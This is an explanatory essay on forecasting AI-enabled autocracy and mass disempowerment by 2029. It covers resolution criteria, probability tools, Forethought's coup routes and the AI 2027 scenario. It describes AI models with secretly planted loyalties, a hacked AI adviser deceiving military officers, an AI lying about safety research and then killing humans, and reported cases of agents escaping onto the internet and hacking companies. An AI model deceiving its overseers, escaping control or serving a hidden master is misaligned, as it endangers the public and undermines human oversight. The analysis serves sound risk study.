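# Forecasting AI autocracy and mass disempowerment within a few years: the evidence and how to weigh it

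## What exactly is being predicted, and the tools for judging it

AI autocracy is rule by one person or a small group, free of real elections and legal checks, that could not have arisen or lasted without artificial intelligence (AI). Mass disempowerment is a broader outcome in which most people lose the practical ability to influence government, the economy or their own circumstances, either to a few people or to AI systems. Both are a concern because rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI did their work, their refusal would no longer constrain rulers. Several researchers, and the head of at least one leading AI company, have argued that this could happen soon. How likely either outcome is in the near term, meaning from December 2026 to the end of 2029, depends first on how it is defined.

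### Predictions that sound alike

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which AI systems learn to do AI research, improve rapidly and surpass human ability in 2027. Scott Alexander summarised the ending in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. If the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, it "could move against humans as early as 2030". If it does what its makers want, power goes by default to "a double-digit number of tech oligarchs and US executive branch members", a group Alexander thought too divided to be crushingly dictatorial.

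Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given shorter timelines, but for AI capability and job disruption rather than for changes in who governs. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted his expectation that there may be "AI that is more capable than everyone in only 1–2 years", along with disruption to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, predicts in *The Problem* (2024) that if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade, "the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe". This outcome would be bad for the oligarchs as well as for everyone else.

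Suppose that in late 2029 AI outperforms every human expert, and the governing party in the United States has just lost a free election. Amodei's forecast about capability would have come true, MIRI's would look wrong or at least premature, and there would be no AI autocracy. A reader who had treated all three predictions as "AI takes over by 2030" would not know what to conclude.

The dates in *AI 2027* are also less certain than the title suggests. 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI, but the medians, the dates by which each contributor gave even odds, ranged from 2028 to 2035. Alexander described the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which means about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that fast. In the branch where the machines turn on people, they do so in 2030 at the earliest, so that branch would miss a 2029 deadline even if everything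 ran on schedule.

### Four different outcomes

Behind such predictions stand four outcomes, which differ in who ends up with power, how fast, and whether anyone can undo the result.

| Outcome | Who ends up with power | How fast | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup | One person or a small group | Days or months, once the AI is in place | Hard, because there are few human supporters left to desert |
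| Backsliding helped by AI | A leader already in office, and allies | Usually years | Yes, by voting, for as long as votes count |
| Gradual disempowerment | Whoever or whatever no longer needs human work: firms, states, AI systems | Years to decades | Perhaps not, once people have lost their leverage |
| AI takeover | AI systems | Possibly sudden | Probably not |

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that uses AI in place of the human supporters a coup normally needs. The main source for the idea is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which cites a widespread belief that sufficiently capable AI could plausibly arrive "within the next 5 or 10 years", or by 2030 or 2035.

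Democratic backsliding is a decline in the quality of a democracy. It may end in democratic breakdown, when the country falls below a stated threshold for counting as a democracy. In the AI-assisted form, a leader who initially holds office legally uses AI for surveillance, propaganda or finding weak points in the constitution. These uses don't require machines that can replace an army, so backsliding can begin with much weaker AI than a robot coup would need.

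Gradual disempowerment does not require anyone to plan it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes firms and governments replacing people with machines that do the work better, under pressure from rivals that have already done so. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. Voting and consumer choice may formally survive but lose their influence, and Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could become "effectively irreversible".

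In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power for themselves. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025) compares this with a coup and finds nearly the same story in both: humanity builds superhuman AI, and the AI seizes power. The difference is whether a small group controls the AI or the AI has aims of its own. A coup can also turn into a takeover. Forethought considers a plotter who relies on an AI that is secretly misaligned. The coup works for a while, and then the AI removes the plotter.

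Scale also causes confusion. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no single institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today, so seizing one state would fall far short of controlling humanity's future. A forecast about one country is easier to check, and either kind of worldwide outcome would probably happen in one country first.

### Two questions that can come out true or false

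In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs break the danger into three parts: AI enables a few actors to gain power, they use it to disempower a majority, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. The first two parts convert well into a testable question, but entrenchment does not, because on 1 January 2030 nobody will be able to tell a regime that will last forever from one that will collapse in 2034. A question with a three-year deadline therefore has to leave out permanence, even though it is a large part of why the subject matters.

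Two working questions therefore replace the loose claim, each with resolution criteria, the written rule that decides whether a forecast came true.

The autocracy question is whether a large democracy will become an AI autocracy by 31 December 2029. The answer is yes if one country meets all of these conditions on that date:

- It has at least 50 million people and was a democracy in 2025 according to V-Dem, a research project that sorts regimes into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies.
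- V-Dem's data for 2029 place it in one of the two autocratic categories.
- Fewer than 100 people control the executive, and they have defied a final court ruling or a binding vote of the legislature and stayed in office.
- At least four of five independent specialists on the country judge that these people could not have gained or kept power without AI.

The disempowerment question is whether most adults in a rich democracy will lose practical political and economic influence because of AI by the same date. Here the conditions are:

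- The country has at least 5 million people, the World Bank puts it in the high-income group, and V-Dem counted it as a democracy for 2025.
- Fewer than half of the people aged 25 to 54 have paid work. The usual figure in rich countries is around four in five.
- At least four of five independent specialists judge that voting, strikes and protest no longer change major policies.
- The same panel names AI as the main cause of both losses.

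A takeover by AI systems counts as mass disempowerment, provided some people survive, because that question does not depend on who gained the power. It does not count as autocracy, because no human group rules. Autocracy can also occur without mass disempowerment, since a dictator who still needs workers could meet the autocracy criteria while most people keep their jobs and some bargaining power.

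The political condition in the disempowerment question is the hardest to judge objectively. A published democracy index would look more objective, but one that relies on the conduct of elections could miss disempowerment that happens without election fraud. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a future in which the candidate with the best handouts wins, voters are growing rich and do not mind, and a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment out of sight. Elections in that country might still be honest. A panel could recognize the problem, but it could also miss it if the same oligarchs shape what the panel reads, so a "no" on this question deserves less trust than a "no" on the other.

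### How a word changes the answer

The autocracy question requires that AI was necessary, not just that the new rulers used it. The wording matters because by 2029 almost any government or plotter will use AI for something, even if only to draft speeches. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that some large democracy breaks down by the deadline, and expects that the new rulers would use AI in 90% of such cases but that it would be indispensable in only 5%. With these invented figures, the forecast is 0.5% if AI must be necessary and 9% if it only has to be used.

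The kind of democracy matters as much. To count as a liberal democracy under V-Dem's classification, a country needs fair elections, courts and a legislature that restrain the executive, and protection for individual rights. It can lose that label if its government packs the courts, even while the opposition still has a real chance of winning the next election. If the same forecaster sees a 30% chance that some large country drops out of the liberal category, and again expects AI to play some part in nine out of ten such cases, the probability of a drop involving AI is 27%. The same set of beliefs has now produced both 27% and 0.5%, and either number could appear in a headline about AI and the end of democracy.

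Wording can shift in ordinary prose too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei recalls a 2025 warning that AI "could displace half of all entry-level white collar jobs", but the sentence Axios quoted from the same essay refers to AI disrupting half of them. A clerk who now spends the day checking an AI's work has had their job disrupted but still has it. Only displacement counts toward the disempowerment question, and only on a scale far beyond entry-level office work. Changing "political and economic influence" to "political or economic influence" would let severe unemployment alone meet the definition, even if every democratic institution still worked.

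### Turning evidence into a probability

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined set of comparable cases, called the reference class. For example, if 20 large democracies had three breakdowns over 50 years, or 1,000 country-years, the base rate would be 0.3% per country per year. Counting only the rich countries, with one breakdown in 700 country-years, would lower the rate to about 0.14%. The narrower class resembles the countries of interest more closely, but its rate rests on a single event. No reference class, however carefully chosen, contains past cases with advanced AI.

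A hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard is h every year, the chance of getting through n years without the event is (1-h)^n, so the chance that it happens at some point is

1-(1-h)^n.

If h is 0.3% and n is 3, one country's risk is about 0.9%. But the autocracy question covers every large democracy. If there are twelve, three years contain 36 country-years, and the chance of at least one breakdown is 1-0.997^36, or about 10%. The forecaster above could have reached that figure this way. The calculation treats the countries as independent. If AI threatened them all at once, breakdowns would cluster, and the chance of at least one would be lower for the same average hazard.

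The hazard can also change from year to year. If it is 0.1% in 2027, 0.5% in 2028 and 2% in 2029 because AI keeps improving, the total is 2.6%, and about three quarters of it comes from the final year. If AI progress runs a year late, the hazards become 0.02%, 0.1% and 0.5%, and the total falls to 0.6%. Disagreements about near-term autocracy therefore often come from disagreements about AI timelines.

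The formula can also mislead when applied to long-range forecasts. Wilbin reports that David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gives a 70–80% probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. If the annual hazard is constant over the 74 years from 2027, a 75% probability implies a hazard of about 1.9% a year, or 5.5% over three years. But most of the risk from a gradual process should come late, so 5.5% is probably far too high an estimate of Duvenaud's view for 2029. Doom is also a different outcome from the loss of influence.

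A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will control the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. To estimate the overall risk, someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that both assumptions hold would multiply 0.4 by 23% to get about 9%, then add the risk from scenarios where either assumption fails. The 23% estimate doesn't show how much of that 9% falls before 2030.

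A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. If they give each of 50 events a 10% chance, about five should happen. If fifteen do, their probabilities were too low. We can learn very little about calibration from a single event. If someone gave an AI autocracy a 2% chance and it happened, they may have judged badly or just been unlucky.

The Brier score measures accuracy as the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, which are coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% for something that happens scores (0.9-1)^2, or 0.01, and a forecast of 60% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.36, for an average of 0.185. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. The score barely separates forecasters on rare events. If no AI autocracy appears by the deadline,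 a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001 and one who said 10% scores 0.01, so both look excellent even though the second gave the event ten times the probability.

A likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose the probability of an AI autocracy in some country is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, and its president then replaces senior civil servants with AI systems controlled only by the president's office. If such a step has a 60% chance of occurring in a country on the way to AI autocracy and a 15% chance otherwise, the ratio is 4, the odds become 4 to 49, and the probability rises to about 7.5%. An alarming event that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the forecast.

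### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, report that by March 2026 Anthropic had found hacking ability at the level of a nation-state in its Mythos model, and that agents at OpenAI escaped onto the internet and by July were breaking into other companies. So AI already has the capacity for cyber offence, which Forethought considers one of the abilities most useful to a plotter, and some AI systems already act against their developers' wishes. AI has less control over physical force. Amodei wrote in January that drone warfare was "not fully autonomous yet", and armies and police still consist of people who can disobey. No rich democracy is close to the employment threshold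 in the disempowerment question.

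## Arguments that AI could bring rule by a few within years, and the replies

Forethought bases its argument that AI could enable coups on rulers' need for cooperation from people who can refuse it. Established democracies rarely see even an attempted military coup, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. A plotter has to win over many people at once, while each of them wonders what the others will do.

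AI could let someone take power without winning other people over. The systems Forethought describes would surpass top human experts in the skills most useful for taking power, such as strategic planning, weapons development and hacking, and could also control robots that replace soldiers and labourers. If these systems were as efficient as the human brain, a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies by 2030.

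However, a government that handed all its paperwork to AI might still rely on the technicians who keep the data centres running and the crews who repair the power lines, who could constrain it by walking out. Forethought accepts that full automation won't happen overnight. But a ruler who needs 5,000 people can pay them more and watch them far more closely than one who needs five million, so even partial automation would weaken this check on the ruler's power.

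At its current rate of improvement, AI could automate office work within a few years. Manual work will take longer, because building robots that match people at every physical task still requires significant technical progress. Before 2030, AI could plausibly replace many officials and analysts, at most some soldiers, and hardly any electricians.

### Loyal machines and private access

Forethought says an AI workforce has "singular loyalty" if it obeys one leader or a small group ahead of the law and everyone else. The obvious safeguard is to train government and military systems to refuse illegal orders, and there would be real pressure to do so, but this doesn't settle what the systems should do when an order's legality is disputed. If a president and a supreme court disagree about what the constitution allows, someone must have decided beforehand whom the systems will obey, and a president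 who is lawfully commander-in-chief has a respectable claim to be obeyed. In a war or a pandemic, people would scrutinize that claim much less.

A company chief could get a workforce of obedient AI soonest, perhaps within months of AI being able to do the engineers' jobs, because nobody outside the company has to approve it. A ministry would probably take years, because it has to get past procurement rules, unions and courts. Before 2030, obedient AI is plausible inside a company and possible in parts of a civil service, but an obedient AI army would probably require a war.

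A secret loyalty is harder to guard against, because the AI appears to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. In Forethought's account, the person most likely to plant one is the head of an AI company that no longer has human staff. Each generation of models could pass the loyalty on to the next, until the armed forces were using a model that had it.

Auditors could look for secret loyalties in AI models. In 2025, the deception developers could train into a model was still basic and easy to discover, and detection may well improve as fast as concealment. Forethought replies that auditors might have much weaker AI than the company they were auditing, and too little access to its training data and the insides of its models. Even so, AI would first have to do nearly all of a company's research, and a military would then have to buy and field the results. Both steps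 are slow. Fielding a secretly loyal army by the end of 2029 would require far faster procurement than is usual in peacetime.

Under exclusive access, a few executives or officials would keep the strongest AI to themselves, probably citing security, and use it to gain power over everyone who lacked it. They wouldn't need anyone else to adopt anything. Companies already have a mild form of exclusive access, since they use new models internally for months before releasing them. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever ranked first on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, and Forethought expects rising costs or a government merger to reduce the number of leading developers further.

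Competition between companies is the natural protection against this. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's rivals are three to nine months behind. At an ordinary pace, a rival three months behind can soon match whatever the leader does. But if AI made the leader's algorithms improve 25 times as fast as they would with human researchers, the leader would make more than six years of normal progress in three months. With a twofold speed-up, it would make six months of normal progress in that time, which rivals could probably survive. A company could therefore easily have exclusive access before 2030, but how much power that would give it by then depends on how much AI speeds up AI research.

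### Taking control of an army

Forethought describes four ways in which military AI could enable a coup. Autonomous weapons might obey one person because their command structure was badly designed, or because they had a secret loyalty to that person. Someone with far better hacking AI than everyone else might seize some of these weapons and disable the rest. A leader or a company might also quickly and secretly build a new force, even if the regular army had no autonomous weapons.

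Jake Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, thinks that people who tell such stories misunderstand what an army is made of. The US has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Steckler points out in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) that its aircraft, ships, tanks and small arms are mostly locked up, operated by people and disconnected from the internet. He was responsible for roughly $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons, and virtually all of it would have kept working even if AI agents had controlled the entire internet and power grid. Most drones that armies now call AI-enabled still have pilots, and someone has to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

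Replacing all this would be slow. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles made mounted troops obsolete, and the Pentagon used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019.

Steckler argues against the idea that rogue AI could overthrow governments. A human plotter may start from a better position, because a president doesn't need to hack into a base when the guards will open the gate. But the president also faces an obstacle, because the army's helicopters have crews who can refuse to fly. The military's reliance on people is the best evidence against a robot coup in the near term, whoever is behind it.

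One reply is that a plotter needs much less than a whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene. Another is that military competition could end the delays, especially if AI researchers were designing much better weapons every few months. The United States kept cavalry horses into the 1940s, but it was producing tens of thousands of tanks within two years of entering the Second World War. Steckler's examples are of bureaucracies under little pressure, and a frightened government might behave differently.

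Militaries could therefore plausibly field a few autonomous units before 2030, but not replace most of their soldiers. A plotter with a few loyal units would still have to persuade the human majority to stand aside. Forethought describes a possible coup in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell all of them that the takeover has already succeeded. This kind of coup needs no robots, so it could happen sooner, but it could fail if a few commanders checked the claim with each other by telephone.

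### Would anyone see it coming?

Forethought grants that building a military force today is slow and visible, and that the authorities would shut down a private army long before it could threaten them. It replies that AI could do more weapons research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and that automated factories could then build the weapons without human workers who might reveal what they were building.

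That argument deals with whistleblowers better than with outsiders who might notice the project. A robot factory needs land, electricity and many deliveries, and a company that bought them unusually fast would attract attention from rivals, the tax office and foreign spies. In *AI 2027*, about 250 cleared people and several Chinese agents know what the leading company's newest AI can do, and China steals the model within a month. Steckler adds that each physical bottleneck takes time to clear, and that people become more alert to AI risks in the meantime.

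Noticing preparations for a coup only helps if someone can stop it. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that Congress and the courts don't restrain the company in their story because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. Before 2030, a warning would probably be enough to stop a company from building a private army, because the state could send soldiers to close the factory, but it would offer less protection against the person who commands those soldiers.

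### Dismantling a democracy from the inside

A leader already in office has an easier route. Governments rarely use many of their legal powers in full because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a tax authority could examine every return, permit and donation connected with the opposition while leaving the governing party's allies alone. A leader could also use loyal AI to replace officials who might refuse or leak an order, including those in bodies that exist to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions. Forethought also expects exclusive access to better AI to strengthen the leader's propaganda and legal manoeuvres.

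The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the argument about propaganda, predicting in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They also note that many had thought AI manipulation of elections was imminent, but it had not happened. Opposition parties and newspapers can use AI too, and a good model can help a lawyer find flaws in a government's case as easily as it can help the government find loopholes in the constitution.

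These points count against superhuman persuasion more than against selective enforcement. Auditing 10,000 opponents takes patience and access to their files, and a government could soon have both. The opposition cannot do the same because it has no power to audit anyone. If only the president's office has the best AI, the opposition's lawyers will also be at a disadvantage.

Of all the steps, this one could most easily happen before 2030. A leader who began in 2027 would have three years and could start with AI that already exists. But elected leaders have dismantled democracies without AI, so AI's contribution is hard to isolate. Even if a large democracy broke down in 2029 after an AI-assisted purge of the civil service, the specialists who judge the autocracy question might reasonably decide that the purge would have succeeded without AI.

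### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues start from the two ways people keep large institutions responsive. One is explicit action, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions can't function without human work and thought, so they have to look after the people who supply it. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

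Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. In the US, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI did the work, income would go to whoever owned the AI, and firms would make what those owners wanted. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or even food because machines outbid them.

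Culture has had a similar safeguard because ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI that can write, recommend and respond to cultural material could keep such a belief going without those communities.

The closest precedent for the state is countries that live on oil. Rulers who don't need their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable, and can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. AI profits could have the same effect, and a state with advanced AI might not need human soldiers and police, as oil states still do. But Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Where institutions are already strong, a government's independence from taxpayers may do far less damage.

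Voters would presumably notice that they were losing their incomes and demand a share of the profits. Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution would move the problem from the economy to politics, because citizens who live on government payments have lost their economic leverage over the government, while the government has gained leverage over them. Regulation has a similar drawback, because a state strong enough to protect its citizens from AI-made culture also has more control over what they read.

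*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, also objects that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their power. In societies that still hold elections, millions of angry voters could support heavy taxes on AI or bans on its use in whole occupations, and politicians would have strong reason to propose them. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would defeat such efforts, since a country that held back would fall behind one that didn't. That is plausible over several decades, but a country could protect its workers for three years without falling far behind.

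The argument is therefore more convincing about the direction of change than about its speed. For most people to lose their economic leverage by the end of 2029, labour's share of income would have to fall further in three years than it has in the past hundred. Rising pay would not be much reassurance, because in a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do all of them. A gradual process could look harmless until quite late, but on this evidence it would still be in its early stages in 2030 unless something made AI improve much faster.

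### The feedback loop that sets the dates

*AI 2027* describes how AI could improve that fast by doing AI research. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains a model that doubles the speed at which the company's algorithms improve, and the next model triples it. In March 2027, a third model becomes a superhuman programmer. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed.

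Even with all that labour, algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be with humans alone. Programming is just one part of research, and the company soon has more programming capacity than it can use. It is harder to train AI to decide which experiments are worth running, because feedback is slow and there is less data. Historically, about half of AI progress has come from better algorithms and half from more computing power, so Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that quadrupling the speed of algorithmic progress roughly doubles the overall pace.

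Research speeds up much more once AI can do the rest of the work as well. In the scenario's summary, a superhuman AI researcher multiplies the pace of research by 25, so a year's research at the human pace takes about two weeks. A superintelligent researcher multiplies the pace by 250, and full superintelligence, which arrives at the end of 2027, multiplies it by 2,000.

OpenBrain then discovers that its AI has been lying about safety research and has to decide whether to slow down. If it races on, the government uses the AI throughout the military and civil service, robots multiply, and the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon. If OpenBrain slows down, researchers build a superintelligence that obeys a committee of company leaders and government officials, who gain power over humanity's fate and use it fairly well. The summary doesn't mention the committee defying a court or legislature,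 so even this ending might not count as an AI autocracy under the definition used here.

Both endings depend on the loop working, and there is now some evidence that it has started. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports the main results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved by about 29 points a year on a combined index of test scores, up from about 15 before, and METR estimates the new rate at 1.9 times the old one. METR guessed that by October 2026 perhaps 80% of the extra speed came from AI. If so, AI would be making progress roughly 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

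The group behind *AI 2027* changed its forecast within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this acceleration puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they all now expect that at some point in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, goes further and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

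Much of this depends on one estimate for one company. A speed-up of 1.7 is important, but it is far smaller than 25. METR's 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and the speed-up could be as low as 1.1 under different assumptions about how hard the test questions are. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence. Most of the tests also have clear goals and checkable answers, and an AI that keeps improving at those may improve more slowly at deciding what to investigate.

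A delay of a year or two matters a great deal when the deadline is the end of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, coding would be fully automated in late 2027 and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. That would leave a small group about six months to use its new AI to take political control. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a later scenario from the same group, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments don't intervene, which is after the deadline. Only a date like the one implied by the November forecast, perhaps early 2028, would give a small group much time.

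### From the laboratory to everyone else

Even very rapid research might change little outside the laboratory at first. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence emerges in relative isolation, with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI advances through repeated real-world use and will take decades to change society.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from AI research to everyday use into four stages. Someone invents a method, others build a product with it, people learn to use the product, and organisations and laws change to accommodate it. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, give the example of a language model that becomes an AI code editor, which people then use to make simple apps. Each stage has its own speed limit. Nearly a year after OpenAI first released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users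 were using them on any given day. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved knows the delay is harmful.

On this view, a more capable model doesn't help much, because the obstacles lie outside it. Even an AI that could redesign itself overnight couldn't make a hospital rewrite its procedures or a legislature change the law. Similarly, self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could collect data from real roads only as fast as safety allowed.

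The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that hospitals are among the most cautious. The AI companies, the government and the military matter most to the project's *AI 2027* forecast. The companies have few regulations to slow them down and already use their own models. In one survey, 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025, the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, more than a year before similar deals appear in the scenario.

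The reply is strong for AI autocracy but weak for mass disempowerment. A few hundred people in a company and a president's office could adopt AI quickly enough to gain a large advantage, even if hospitals and other institutions adopted it slowly. But most adults can't lose their economic leverage until firms of every kind have reorganised around AI, which is the slow process Narayanan and Kapoor describe. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours. That share is surely higher now, but it would have to rise enormously to threaten most people's livelihoods by 2029.

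The military is also slow to adopt AI, despite its contracts. A Pentagon office can buy access to a model in a month, but Steckler's helicopters will still need pilots. Even *AI 2027* describes Pentagon bureaucracy delaying the use of OpenBrain's AI in late 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to this. METR's findings make that judgement look too confident, but Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument was always about what happens after the research is done.

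### Possible is not the same as probable

A causal argument can show that an outcome is possible by describing a way to reach it in which no step breaks a law of nature or requires people to behave bizarrely. The arguments for AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment both do this. Causal arguments can also show what has to happen first. A coup that relies on an army of robots can't happen until the robots exist, whereas selective prosecution of opponents can begin this year. If there are no autonomous military units in 2028 and no large gap between the leading AI companies, several of the ways a coup could happen by 2029 will already be ruled out.

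A scenario can't show how likely its outcome is. A story with ten steps, each of them possible, could have a one in three or a one in a million chance of coming true, and readers couldn't tell which from the story alone. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but still called their task impossible and their story one of many possible futures.

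Stories also mislead because detail makes them convincing. Forethought illustrates its argument with a story in which the US government puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge of a national AI project in 2030. He replaces the researchers with loyal AI, makes its successors secretly loyal to him, waits for the army to adopt them and then surrounds the White House with combat robots. This is much easier to picture than "somebody uses AI to seize power", but much less probable, because it is only one of many ways that could happen.

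The conjunction fallacy is judging a detailed scenario more likely than a general one that includes it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who named it, tested professional forecasters in 1982. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that US-Soviet relations would then be broken off. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its scenario required an extra event. The invasion made the break in relations easier to believe by supplying a reason for it.

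If a scenario needs six independent developments and each has a 70% chance, the whole scenario has about a 12% chance (0.7^6). Steckler makes the same point about AI takeovers, arguing that one could imagine a superintelligence overcoming any single obstacle, but that the "compounding unlikelihood" of all the necessary events makes the worst outcomes improbable.

That reasoning has two limits. The steps aren't independent, since very rapid AI progress would make hoarded access, automated ministries and autonomous weapons all more likely. And 12% would be the probability of only one route to the outcome. If Reeves never gets the job, a general might still hack the army's drones, or a president might stop obeying the courts. Vivid detail can also make the sceptical case seem stronger than it is. Cavalry horses and floppy disks are memorable, but they are two examples from a very large institution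 that has sometimes changed quickly.

One way to avoid being swayed by a good story is to remove its details one at a time and check whether the ending still follows. This ending doesn't depend on Dr Reeves or the robots outside the White House. But if AI research doesn't accelerate, the remaining risk before 2030 is mostly that an elected leader dismantles a democracy with some help from AI.

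## Probability estimates built up step by step

One way to attach a number to a scenario is to split it into stages, estimate the chance of each stage on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For three stages the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Suppose there is a 20% chance that by some date AI can do most of a government's office work, a 30% chance that, if so, a president fills the ministries with AI that obeys only the president, and a 10% chance that, if that happens too, the president defies the courts and stays in office. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the whole scenario a probability of 0.6%. This method is valid for any events, so if the answer is wrong, either the inputs are wrong or the stages leave something out.

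### Carlsmith's six stages

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith applied this method to AI takeover in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first released in April 2021. He estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power against their makers' intentions would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, to estimate the probability of the same six stages. They first answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform. Their figures below are the medians of their final answers, from May 2023.

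| Stage, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI that plans, understands power and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that is unsafe but still attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
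| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| This grows until almost all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

All these estimates are out of date. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, and the superforecasters finished theirs before any of today's leading AI systems existed. The table is still useful for seeing what the two sides disagreed about.

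Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed less about the technology than about what powerful AI would do to society and how society would respond. The first three stages, which cover whether the world will face powerful AI that is hard to make safe, multiply to 21% for Carlsmith and 42% for the superforecasters. The last three multiply to 25% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters, about fifty times lower.

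Multiplying the first four stages together gives nearly the same chance of AI doing a trillion dollars of damage, 13.5% for Carlsmith and 10.4% for the superforecasters. They differ much more on the fifth stage, where Carlsmith gave such a disaster a 40% chance of growing into a permanent loss of human control and the superforecasters gave it 5%. The sixth stage is largely a moral judgement about whether a world run by AI would be bad, which doesn't affect whether most people lose their influence. Leaving it out shrinks the gap between the two final estimates from about twenty-fivefold to tenfold.

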